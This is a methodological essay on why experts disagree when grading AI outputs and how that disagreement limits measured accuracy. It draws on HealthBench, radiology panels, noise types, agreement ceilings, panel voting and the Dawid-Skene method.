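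Experts who agree on which qualities matter may still weight them differently, as the two physicists did with accuracy and ease of understanding. One of the psychiatrists asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Another put empathy and practical next steps first, because a safe but cold response might make a person close the chat and never try again. Researchers can tell experts which quality comes first, but this replaces the experts' priorities with the researchers'.

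Finally, some questions have no single right answer. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Raters preferred different versions, and more care or information would not show which was better. To get a single answer, researchers would have to ask a different question, such as which version a cook could follow.

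It can be hard to tell which of these causes explains a disagreement. The psychiatrists also rated how well each response handled "boundaries and ethical disclaimers". One gave high scores only if the AI explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The two psychiatrists' average scores differed by 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

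Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values. But the scores would probably have been much closer if one sentence in the instructions had said whether a response needs an explicit reminder. Even then, the psychiatrists might have disagreed about whether AI systems should give the reminder, because clearer instructions can remove a disagreement from the ratings without resolving it.

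### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy expert Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein classify disagreements by statistical pattern rather than cause. They use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the main types.

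*Level noise* is variation in how high or low judges' verdicts are on average. If one editor scores three stories 5, 6 and 7 and another scores them 7, 8 and 9, they differ only in level. *Pattern noise* is variation in how judges respond to particular cases. If the second editor instead scores the stories 9, 8 and 7, the editors also rank the stories in opposite orders.

Part of pattern noise is stable, because an editor who loves long sentences will probably still love them next month. The rest is *occasion noise*, which comes from passing circumstances such as fatigue or time pressure. A score is then the sum of five parts:

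score = overall average + case + judge's level + judge's stable response to the case + occasion

If the parts are independent, their variances add, so researchers can estimate how much each contributes. But to separate the last two, they need the same judge to assess the same case more than once.

The psychiatrists' boundary ratings contain a lot of level noise, meaning that some psychiatrists were stricter overall than others. The strictest gave 92% of the responses a score of 2. These differences in strictness probably explain why Krippendorff's alpha was negative (−0.203). Jafari and colleagues instead infer from the negative alpha that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. But the intraclass correlation was positive (0.087). Differences in strictness can reduce this coefficient but can't change its sign, so the psychiatrists' rankings of the responses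 were, if anything, slightly similar.

These types of noise don't match the five causes one to one. A missed error may be occasion noise if the expert was tired, but stable pattern noise if she lacks the knowledge to notice it. Different readings of a criterion can make one expert stricter on every case or only on some. Measuring the noise helps narrow down why experts disagree, but doesn't identify the cause.

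### What explains disagreement in HealthBench?

In HealthBench, physicians marked whether AI responses met criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to identify the sources of the physicians' disagreement by fitting a statistical model to the variance in the "met" and "not met" labels. Which physician did the marking explained 2.4% of the variance, and which criterion was being marked explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was variation from case to case.

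The 15.8% mostly reflects differences in how hard the criteria are to meet, which physicians can agree on. When the researchers modeled disagreement itself, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance.

Only part of the 81.8% is disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret it as pattern and occasion noise, but their model had no separate term for the case, so the figure also includes differences between good and bad responses that both physicians recognized. The published figures allow a rough estimate of each part. For yes-or-no labels from two judges, the variance within a case is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11 here. The total variance was 0.18, so disagreement makes up about 62% of it. Subtracting the 2.4% for physicians' leniency leaves about 60%. The rest of the 81.8%, about 22% of the total variance, is variation between cases on which physicians agreed.

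By the same estimate, differences in leniency account for only about 4% of the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns reduced disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. The psychiatrists differed much more in strictness. They used a five-point scale, which gives strict and lenient raters more room to differ, and there were only three of them, whom Jafari and colleagues had chosen for their varied backgrounds.

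The text of a case was little help in predicting disagreement. A model given numerical representations of the meaning of each prompt, response and criterion did no better than chance. No two medical specialties had significantly different disagreement rates. Kim and colleagues also found that an AI model sometimes wrongly predicted whether scientists would agree, with errors in both directions.

Two features did predict disagreement to some extent. The first was response quality, measured by how often physicians marked a response's criteria as met. Physicians disagreed on 38.5% of cases when a response's pass rate was below half, but on 1.9% when it was above 94%. They split most on middling responses. This is partly arithmetic, because a response can't have a 50% pass rate on a criterion unless physicians split. The relationship weakened but persisted when the researchers left each case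 out of its own quality score.

The second was missing information. A separate group process had labeled some prompts by the type of uncertainty they involved:

| Type of uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | (baseline) |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

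The odds of disagreement are the share of cases with disagreement divided by the share without it. They were 0.39 for prompts with missing context or ambiguous phrasing and 0.15 for prompts with no uncertainty, which gives an odds ratio of 2.55.

Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect on disagreement, although the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so a modest effect is still possible. This may be because the physicians were judging the response, not the treatment. Two physicians can both be unsure whether a treatment works and still agree that a good response should say so.

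Missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but a small share of variance can still reflect a useful effect. If disagreement on prompts with these problems fell to the rate for prompts without uncertainty, total disagreement in this sample would drop from about 19% to 13%. That assumes the problems caused the extra disagreement. The model, as described, didn't adjust for the criteria, so some of the difference may have come from physicians judging these prompts by harder criteria.

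Most of the disagreement would still remain, and the data can't show why. Nearly all cases had only two graders, so a split could mean that one physician made a mistake almost no colleague would have made, or that physicians in general are evenly divided. No physician judged the same case twice, so stable differences look the same as momentary ones. The disagreement that the model doesn't explain may therefore come from a combination of all five causes.

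### Do experts agree with themselves?

Having experts judge the same case more than once would help show whether their disagreements reflect lasting differences. If an expert changes her own verdict as often as she disagrees with a colleague, their disagreements are no sign of a lasting difference. Medical studies suggest that experts often change their verdicts. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey in which surgeons considered the same 19 hypothetical cases twice. On 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the responses changed. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at the same biopsy repeated a diagnosis of atypia, or abnormal cells, only 53% of the time. These were borderline cases, so pathologists are probably more consistent on ordinary ones.

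*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to open-ended AI work. Nine experts scored AI-written business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. When experts scored some of the proposals again about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were the same, 37.5% rose by one point, and 25% fell by one point. The paper doesn't give the number of repeated scores, but the percentages are exact eighths, so there may have been as few as eight.

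The experts also described their criteria in a questionnaire. If they could fully explain how they judged, their descriptions should have helped an AI model predict their scores. The researchers modified a small model to imitate each expert, first using only the expert's professional background and then adding the stated criteria. Adding the criteria improved the predictions for one expert, made no difference for another and worsened them for the other seven.

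Lin and colleagues suggest that experts can't put all of their judgment into words. They also note that the experts wrote their explanations after scoring and may have been rationalizing. The model may also have been bad at using written criteria, since the researchers tested only one small model and one method of modifying it. But if experts really can't say how much weight they give each criterion, it will be harder to write instructions that lead them to the same verdict.

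### Error or information?

Kahneman and his co-authors emphasize disagreement as a source of error. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony gives the example of two doctors who reach different diagnoses, at least one of which must be wrong. But he uses "noise" only for unwanted variation and says variation is sometimes desirable. In Issues' *Understanding Noise in Human Judgments*, a reader responding to another interview with Kahneman objected to the implication that people would be better off if everyone reached roughly the same decisions.

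In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue that disagreement is often informative. They asked people to identify how two medical terms in a sentence were related. Everyone agreed when a sentence called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus, but people disagreed about a sentence that said DDT had been used against the insects that spread typhus while antibiotics were scarce. A reader can infer from the second sentence that antibiotics treat typhus, but it doesn't clearly say so. The disagreement revealed this ambiguity, which a single label would have hidden.

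They also warn that stricter guidelines can raise agreement without improving the labels. One set of guidelines told annotators to treat geographic relations as fixed. Under this rule, annotators had to read a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the chaos in the nation's capital as saying that she was there, although one clear reading is that she was not.

Aroyo and Welty go too far, however, when they claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. Whether a patch crashes on a particular input doesn't depend on how many reviewers think it will. They also accept that workers can be wrong, because their own method marks workers as low quality if they consistently disagree with everyone else. And they report accuracy scores for experts and crowd workers, which require some standard of correctness.

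Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, takes a more moderate position. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the different views can't all hold. She doesn't count errors, such as lapses of attention, as variation. She contrasts researchers who try to resolve variation, for instance by majority vote, with those who preserve it. She acknowledges that errors are still difficult to separate from informative variation.

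Two years later, Zhang and colleagues examined why annotators disagreed when rating AI responses in two collections. They found errors in 14% of the sampled disagreements in one collection and 24% in the other. Differences over preferred length or level of detail were more common, at 38% and 44%. One disagreement could have several causes. They concluded that most disagreements came from individual preferences rather than mistakes.

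But the researchers apparently inferred these causes by reading the responses. An annotator who overlooked an error in a short response might seem to prefer short responses, so the study may undercount annotators' mistakes. The researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

More recent work has strengthened the case for preserving disagreement, but not for treating all of it as legitimate. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers and argues that standard practice often mistakes different perspectives for noise. It adds that agreement can be misleading, because poorly paid workers may give the answers they think an employer wants, and people who check an AI's suggested label tend to accept it if it seems plausible.

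*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical framework that includes a test of whether a single shared truth or a separate truth for each person better fits a given task. Testing each task is more useful than adopting one view for all open-ended work, since a single research report can contain a wrong citation, an ambiguous claim and a style that only some experts like. Researchers could also ask the experts to judge the report again, then show them the cited source and clarify the criteria. If the experts still disagreed, the cause would more likely be a difference in priorities or taste than a slip.

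## How disagreement limits measured accuracy

Whatever its causes, disagreement among experts lowers the score of any judge scored against them. Many researchers treat the rate at which experts agree as an upper limit on that score. On this view, if two experts agree on 71% of items, no judge can be expected to match an expert on more than 71%.

The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) was that disagreement between annotators limits a program's measured accuracy. In the study, 83 native speakers labeled more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages as negative, neutral or positive, and the researchers trained programs to predict the labels. The Polish program's Krippendorff's alpha against the labels peaked at 0.536, just below the 0.571 between annotators. The Slovenian program peaked at 0.459, just below 0.485. Lv and colleagues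 (2026) made the same claim about research reports. Their best model picked the experts' preferred report in 65.68% of test pairs. They concluded that the model had closed most of the gap to the "human-agreement ceiling" of 71.4%, and that its remaining errors came largely from ambiguous pairs rather than its limited ability.

An agreement rate compares two people who both make mistakes. A judge who makes fewer mistakes than either could agree with each of them more often than they agree with each other. The size of this gap depends on how the disagreement is spread across items, and two simple models describe the extremes.

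### If experts make independent mistakes

Suppose that every comparison between two reports has a right answer, and that each expert finds it with probability *p*, regardless of the pair and of what other experts decide. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1))/2

If *a* is 0.71, *p* is about 0.824. The equation has a second solution, 0.176, because experts who were wrong 82% of the time would agree just as often. Choosing the higher value assumes that experts do better than chance.

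In this model, an expert is right 82% of the time, so a perfect judge matches that expert 82% of the time. Two experts match each other 71% of the time, which is 11 points below the perfect judge's ceiling.

Now take a judge who is right with probability *q* and whose mistakes are independent of the expert's. The judge's measured accuracy is

*m* = *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) = ½ + (2*p* − 1)(*q* − ½)

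The factor 2*p* − 1 equals √(2*a* − 1), or about 0.65 at 71% agreement. The measured difference in accuracy between any two judges is therefore about 65% of the true difference.

| Judge's true accuracy | Measured accuracy against one expert |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 70% | 63% |
| 80% | 69% |
| 90% | 76% |
| 100% | 82% |

If an AI's help raised non-experts' true accuracy from 60% to 70%, researchers would expect to measure a gain of about 6.5 points instead of 10. They would need about two and a half times as many comparisons to detect the smaller gain as reliably. Non-experts with AI help would still score higher on average, but a small experiment could easily miss the difference.

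### If some items are toss-ups

It is unrealistic to assume that all comparisons are equally hard, since some pairs of reports have an obvious winner. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009), go to the opposite extreme. They divide items into easy ones, on which all annotators agree, and hard ones, on which each annotator tosses a coin. If *c* is the share of easy items and the coins are fair, then

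*a* = *c* + (1 − *c*)/2

and *c* is 2*a* − 1. At 71% agreement, 42% of items are clear and the other 58% are toss-ups.

In this model the common claim is correct. Any judge matches an expert on half of the toss-ups, so even one who gets every easy item right can expect a measured accuracy of only 71%. When chance agreement is 50%, 2*a* − 1 also equals kappa, which is why Beigman Klebanov and Beigman interpret kappa as an estimate of the share of easy items.

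Toss-ups also make it harder to compare judges. If one judge is 10 percentage points more accurate than another on the clear items, the measured difference over the whole test is only 4.2 points, which luck on the toss-ups can easily hide. In a test of 500 pairs, 290 would be toss-ups, and two equally good judges who decided them independently could differ by up to about 24 correct answers, or nearly 5 percentage points, in 95% of tests.

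Beigman Klebanov and Beigman offer some evidence that annotators guess at random on hard items. When annotators in their metaphor research reviewed their work after four to eight weeks, they retracted some of their judgments. But the researchers call the random-guessing model a simplification, because items may have several degrees of difficulty and people also make mistakes on easy ones.

Three experts per item can't tell these two models apart, but five can. At 71% pairwise agreement, the models predict these splits:

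| Votes of five experts | Independent mistakes | Clear items and toss-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 38% | 46% |
| 4 to 1 | 41% | 18% |
| 3 to 2 | 21% | 36% |

The biggest difference is in how often a single expert dissents. Independent mistakes produce many lone dissenters, while toss-ups produce more even splits.

### How radiologists' votes compare with the models

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, analyze a set of 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists independently marked which of nine findings appeared in each X-ray, and their majority vote was the reference standard. Three other radiologists and several AI models judged the same X-rays.

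Lung opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) is the best finding for testing both models against the published counts, because the majority saw it in about half of the X-rays. Pairs of the five radiologists agreed on it about 77% of the time on average, and the predictions in the table are based on that figure.

| Votes of the five radiologists | Independent mistakes | Actual result | Clear items and toss-ups |
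|---|---|---|---|
| Share of X-rays split 5 to 0 | 50% | 54% | 57% |
| Share split 4 to 1 | 37% | 25% | 14% |
| Share split 3 to 2 | 13% | 21% | 28% |
| Another radiologist matches the majority after 5 to 0 | 87% | 96% | 98% |
| The same after 4 to 1 | 87% | 83% | 50% |
| The same after 3 to 2 | 77% | 62% | 50% |

All six results fall between the two predictions. When one of the five radiologists dissented, the other three radiologists matched the majority 83% of the time, so they weren't just guessing on these X-rays. But they did much better on unanimous X-rays than on evenly split ones, so their mistakes weren't spread evenly across the X-rays. A model in which difficulty varies gradually would probably fit better. Chew and colleagues describe one such model, GLAD, in which the chance of a correct label depends on both the item's difficulty and the annotator's skill.

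Elangovan and colleagues use a simpler model, in which each additional expert's verdict is a biased coin toss. If three of five experts chose the majority verdict, another expert has a 60% chance of choosing it too. On 100 such items, that expert's chance of matching the majority at least 80 times is less than one in 50,000. If nine out of ten experts agree on each item, the chance rises to 99%. Someone who guesses at random scores about 50% either way, so the expert's expected lead over the guesser falls from 40 points at 90% agreement to 10 points at 60%.

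The radiologists' results were close to these predictions. On X-rays that split the panel three to two, the other radiologists matched the majority 63% of the time on average, compared with a predicted 60%.

Low agreement therefore hid a large gap between the radiologists and the AI models. One of the nine findings was whether the X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. On unanimous X-rays, the radiologists were 98% accurate and Google's Gemini 3 was 72% accurate. On those split three to two, the figures were 67% and 62%. Low agreement also affected comparisons between AI models. The older Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3 on the closely split X-rays, but Gemini 3 was ahead on the unanimous ones.

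Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker. For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3 and the radiologists had almost the same F1 overall (0.66 and 0.68), but on unanimous X-rays Gemini 3 scored 0.35 and the radiologists 0.70. But the panel found an enlarged heart in only about six of those 162 X-rays, so a few errors could greatly change the result. The researchers also analyzed about 200,000 mammogram screenings but had no verdicts from an additional doctor. They took the "human" answers from the same labels that made up the reference standard, so humans were bound to score 100% on unanimous cases.

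Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, which would have revealed the gap on support devices. But a test should not consist only of items on which experts agree unanimously, since experts find those easiest.

The paper claims that expected accuracy on evenly split items is 60% for any person or machine. This is too strong, because its model describes a judge who votes like one more expert, not the best possible judge. Suppose 60% of all experts prefer report A to report B. Two experts chosen at random will agree 52% of the time, but a judge who always chooses A will match a random expert 60% of the time.

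### Judges that beat the agreement rate

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) demonstrated this advantage in simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. They gave each item a number, and the higher the number, the more likely a simulated annotator was to answer yes. Two annotators each labeled half of 1,000 training items, and both labeled the same 100 test items. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on the training labels and compared its test answers with each annotator's.

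Over 100 repetitions, kappa averaged 0.16 between the two annotators and 0.35 between the model and an annotator. The corresponding F1 scores were 0.58 and 0.67. The model scored higher because it always gave the likelier answer, while the annotators sometimes gave the other one.

The researchers then made the simulation more realistic. They gave the annotators different thresholds for saying yes and made their answers more consistent. They also withheld from the model some of the information the annotators used, and in half of the tests they added randomness to the model's answers. The model still beat the agreement rate in 46 of 54 combinations, including a fairly realistic one in which the annotators had a kappa of 0.61. In seven of the eight failures, the model's answers were partly random.

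Agreement still predicted the model's performance, with a correlation of 0.48 across the original simulations, which may be one reason the common claim seems plausible. Many models have also scored below the agreement rate because they lacked information that annotators used, not because of a ceiling.

Elangovan and colleagues respond that a model could outscore humans by chance when agreement is low. Chance could explain a single win, but not a clear average advantage over 100 simulations.

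Even the 2016 study of tweets contains exceptions to its own hypothesis. The Bulgarian program's alpha was 0.378, higher than the 0.367 between annotators, and the German program also exceeded its annotators' agreement of 0.344. Mozetič and colleagues argue that agreement below 0.4 is too low to indicate how hard the task is. But the Polish and Slovenian programs also exceeded the agreement between annotators when performance was measured by F1 instead of alpha, and agreement for those languages was above 0.4.

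Most labels in a dataset can be correct even when the sources of evidence behind them often disagree. *TamilEOT* (2026) presents a speech dataset for testing whether a program can tell when a caller has finished speaking. Two sources of evidence for each label agreed on only 62.3% of test clips, but the paper estimates that about 97.1% of the final labels were correct. It treats that figure as the approximate ceiling on measured accuracy, and its best model scored 86.13%, well above the agreement rate. The estimate depends on one listener's check of 197 clips, but it would have to be badly wrong for the ceiling to be as low as 62%.

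### How accurate can the experts be?

The independent-error model estimates experts' accuracy from their agreement, but only by assuming that all experts are equally accurate and all items equally hard. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove a more general result for tasks with any number of labels. Under one main assumption, experts' average accuracy is at most the square root of their mean agreement. The proof has three steps:

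1. Two experts always agree when both are right, so they agree at least as often as both are right.
2. Assume that an expert is at least as likely to be right when a colleague is right as she is in general. The probability that both are right is then at least the product of their individual accuracies.
3. The product of any two experts' accuracies is therefore no greater than their agreement rate. Averaging over all pairs shows that the square of the average accuracy is no greater than the mean agreement.

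At 71% agreement, the bound on expert accuracy is √0.71, or 84%. A perfect judge matches an expert exactly when the expert is right, so its expected agreement with a randomly chosen expert is also at most 84%. The bound is slightly higher than the 82% from the independent-error model because the proof does not count cases in which experts agree on a wrong answer.

When there are few experts, the bound is noticeably higher because the average in step 3 includes each expert paired with herself, and she always agrees with herself. For three experts who agree with one another 71% of the time, the bound is √((3 + 6 × 0.71)/9), or 90%, with these self-pairs and 84% without them. However, the bound without self-pairs is guaranteed only if the experts are equally accurate, or approximately if there are many of them. For example, a perfect expert and one who tosses a coin agree half the time, which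 gives a bound of √0.5, or 71%, but their average accuracy is 75%. In practice, including self-pairs can make a large difference. It raised the bound from 66% to 79% for sentences with five possible sentiment labels and three annotators each.

Xu, Walder and Xu assume that a worker is at least as likely to be right when another worker is right, and they checked this on tasks with known answers. Ten online workers looked at 100 images of 20 to 40 objects and chose the most common color. They were right 83.6% of the time overall and 85.0% of the time when another worker was right. When they chose the most common shape, they were right 54.2% of the time overall and 58.6% of the time when another worker was right. The assumption held in both tasks. The 2023 version of the paper gives two reasons to expect it to hold more generally: people tend to find the same items easy, and they often have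 similar backgrounds.

The assumption could fail for experts with complementary skills. Suppose two code reviewers each judge 80% of changes correctly but never make a mistake on the same change. They agree on 60% of changes, and √0.6 is 77%, which is below their true accuracy of 80%.

Shared mistakes can make experts much less accurate than their agreement suggests, though they don't violate the bound. Suppose all experts make the same mistake on 10% of items and make independent mistakes on the rest. With 71% agreement, their accuracy would be only about 72%, not the 82% that the independent-error model gives. A perfect judge would also score about 72% against one expert's answers. A judge who always gave the experts' most popular answer would score about 82%, because the shared mistakes would count as correct.

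Medical researchers face a similar problem when they evaluate several imperfect tests for a condition that has no definitive test. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* warns that if tests tend to make the same errors, a model that assumes independent errors will overestimate their accuracy. Researchers can check this assumption statistically only if they have more than three tests, and even then the result may be unclear. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of research on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, different assumptions about how errors are related can produce substantially different estimates of accuracy, and with ten or fewer tests it is usually very hard to tell which assumption fits better. Few studies of open-ended AI work have close to ten experts per item. Xu, Walder and Xu recommend collecting a small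 set of known answers where possible, which would let researchers test the experts' accuracy directly.

### The ceiling for numerical scores

When experts give scores instead of choosing between two outputs, researchers often report the correlation between a judge's scores and the experts'. Random variation in either set of scores lowers this correlation. The psychologist Charles Spearman described the effect, called *attenuation*, in 1904:

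observed correlation = true correlation × √(judge's reliability × experts' reliability)

If the judge is perfectly reliable and the true correlation is 1, the observed correlation is expected to reach its maximum, the square root of the experts' reliability. For example, one physician's ratings of harm in AI summaries of wearable data had a reliability of about 0.15, so the expected correlation with them would be only about 0.39 even for an ideal judge.

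The ceiling can be much higher than the score of a typical expert. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 raters scored the fluency of people speaking a second language. The average of their ratings had a reliability of 0.979, which gives a ceiling of 0.99, but a single rater's scores correlated at only 0.62 with that average. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) also reports separate figures for a typical rater and an ideal model. A judge that matches a typical rater may therefore still have plenty of room to improve.

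The ceiling also depends on what researchers average. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared AI judges with workers in many occupations. The workers' average rating for an occupation had an estimated reliability of 0.093, so the maximum correlation was about 0.30. For broader families of occupations, reliability was 0.731, which would give a maximum of about 0.85. The paper warns that such figures are not universal ceilings because they depend on assumptions about measurement error, including that the judge's errors are unrelated to the raters'. A judge could also reach the ceiling by sharing all the raters' biases.

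Attenuation also explains the shrinkage factor for forced choices. If experts choose the two labels equally often, the correlation between two experts' labels is 2*a* − 1, or 0.42 at 71% agreement. The square root of that correlation, 0.65, is the factor in the independent-error model. When some items are toss-ups, a judge can reach a correlation of 0.65 only by giving those items a neutral score, and a judge who must always choose a label can reach only 0.42.

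### What the agreement rate does limit

Measured accuracy can have a ceiling even if some items have no right answer. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) gives the exact ceiling for a judge scored against a randomly chosen annotator. The judge does best by choosing each item's most popular label, so the ceiling is the share of annotators who choose that label, averaged over all items.

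With two labels, the rate at which experts agree limits how often the best possible judge can match an expert. Let *d* be the popular label's lead on an item, meaning the share of experts who choose it minus the share who choose the other. Two experts agree on that item with probability (1 + *d*²)/2, and the best possible judge matches an expert with probability (1 + *d*)/2. At 71% agreement, the average of *d*² is 0.42. The average of *d* is then at least 0.42, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, and at most √0.42, or about 0.65, because the square of an average is never greater than the average of the squares. The ceiling on measured accuracy is therefore between 71% and 82%.

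For lung opacity, where agreement was 77%, the ceiling on accuracy measured against one radiologist is between 77% and 87%. It is 77% if every item is either unanimous or a toss-up, and 87% if the more popular label leads by the same margin on every item. The agreement rate is therefore the lowest value the ceiling can have.

This result assumes that the judge doesn't know which expert will do the marking. If one expert marks everything, a judge who learns her preferences could score above 82%, because some of her disagreements with colleagues are stable and predictable.

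The range is wider for the research reports because Lv and colleagues used the majority vote of three experts as the reference standard. The experts matched their panel's majority 86% of the time, partly because their own votes counted toward it. For an outside judge, the ceiling could be anywhere from 71% to 92%, so the model that scored 65.68% could be 6 to 26 points below it. Lv and colleagues concluded that most of the model's remaining errors came from ambiguous pairs. That would be reasonable if the ceiling were near 71% but not if it were near 92%, and its position can't be determined from three votes per pair.

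Estimating the ceiling directly is also difficult with so few votes. Inoshita tried several methods on texts with an average of 3.41 annotators each. Estimates of the share of one program's emotion-labeling errors that were unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. A figure above 100% would mean that the program had exceeded the ceiling.

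## Panels and adjudicated consensus as a reference standard

Researchers can try to improve on a single expert's verdict by counting several experts' votes or by having someone resolve their disagreements. Both methods produce one label per item, which can make the reference standard seem more certain than it is. How much either method improves the standard depends on why the experts disagreed.

### What more votes add

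When two experts agree on 71% of pairs and make independent mistakes, each is right about 82.4% of the time. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are, and the chance of that is

0.824³ + 3 × 0.824² × 0.176 = 0.92

The majority vote of a five-member panel is right about 96% of the time. A perfect judge matches the panel whenever the panel is right, so it would also score about 96% on average against the panel.

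If the disagreement comes from toss-ups instead, adding votes doesn't make the majority more reliable. In that case, 71% agreement means that 58% of pairs are toss-ups, and the majority of five coin tosses is as unpredictable as a single toss.

| Experts per pair | Perfect judge's score (independent mistakes) | Measured size of a true 10-point gain (independent mistakes) | Perfect judge's score (toss-ups) |
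|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 6.5 points | 71% |
| 3 | 92% | 8.4 points | 71% |
| 5 | 96% | 9.2 points | 71% |
| 7 | 98% | 9.6 points | 71% |

Researchers could find out which column is closer to the truth by convening a second panel and checking how often it agrees with the first. If experts disagree because they make independent mistakes, two panels of three would agree on 85% of pairs and two panels of five on 92%. If they disagree because some pairs are toss-ups, panels of either size would agree on only 71%.

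Most real items probably fall in between. If 60% of all experts prefer report A, a panel of three will choose it 65% of the time and a panel of five 68%. A panel would need about 65 experts to choose A 95% of the time, and even then its choice would show only that most experts prefer A.

Finding out which of two judges is better also takes more expert verdicts with a panel than with one expert per pair. Suppose researchers would need 100 pairs to detect the difference with a perfect reference standard. If experts make mistakes independently, researchers would need about 240 pairs with one expert judging each, or about 143 with three. But the three-expert design takes about 430 verdicts, so it makes sense only if new pairs are scarce or costly to judge. Researchers still need several votes on some of the pairs to measure agreement.

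### Why experts' mistakes are not independent

The idea that larger panels are more accurate goes back to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). If voters choose between two options, each voter is right more than half the time, and their mistakes are independent, then the probability that the majority is right rises toward 100% as the group grows. The theorem also requires that one option be correct, which may not be true of the two answers about the loudspeaker.

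Experts who vote in secret and never speak to each other can still make correlated mistakes, because they may have read the same evidence, learned the same concepts and methods, or worked in the same noisy room. Anything that misleads one of them is then likely to mislead the others. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that in many expert panels every vote depends on one shared body of evidence. The same is true when people compare two research reports. If a report convincingly misquotes a source and nobody opens the source, adding more readers won't catch the error.

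Adding experts to a panel can make its majority verdict less accurate. On a misleading item that each expert has only a 40% chance of judging correctly, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%. If all experts share a mistake on 10% of items, no panel can be right on more than 90%.

One way to describe the loss is to ask how many independent judges a panel is worth. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

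*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.2, five experts are worth 2.8, and no number of experts is worth more than five. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine AI models that classified how two sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth only about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

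Human judges did better on the same kinds of tasks, with ten of them worth roughly four to six independent judges. But this estimate is probably too high. Kohli drew the ten labels for each item at random from 100 annotators' answers and counted the majority answer as correct. Experts who trained together may be more alike than people drawn at random, and a mistake that most of the 100 shared would have counted as the right answer. The second problem would arise in any study of experts, because nobody can calculate the correlation between their errors without knowing which of their verdicts are wrong.

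### Weighting experts with the Dawid-Skene method

A majority vote gives a careful expert and a careless one equal weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a method for estimating how reliable each person is without an answer key. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) traces it to the problem of working out patients' true responses from recorded answers. It works as follows:

1. Guess the right label for every item, for example by majority vote.
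2. Treat these guesses as correct and estimate each expert's *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the expert gives each label when a particular label is right. Also estimate how common each label is.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

For example, suppose the method estimates that one expert is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. The first prefers report A, and the other two prefer report B. If both reports were equally likely to be better beforehand, the first expert's vote makes the odds 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1, for A. The other two votes each divide those odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The final odds are 4 to 1 for A, although B won the vote.

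Confusion matrices also correct for strictness. If a code reviewer rejects nearly everything, her rejections carry little weight but her approvals carry a lot.

The method needs more data than many expert studies collect. With *L* labels, each expert's table contains *L*(*L* − 1) independent numbers, or 20 for a five-point scale. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full version often overfits small datasets. Two experts are too few even with two labels, because the model then has five unknowns and their votes supply only three independent figures.

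The model also makes strong assumptions, including that every item has a true label. According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), it further assumes that each annotator behaves consistently, that an answer depends on the item only through its true label, and that annotators' errors are independent once that label is fixed. It therefore cannot account for differences in difficulty between items with the same true label, although the votes on chest X-rays showed that such differences matter.

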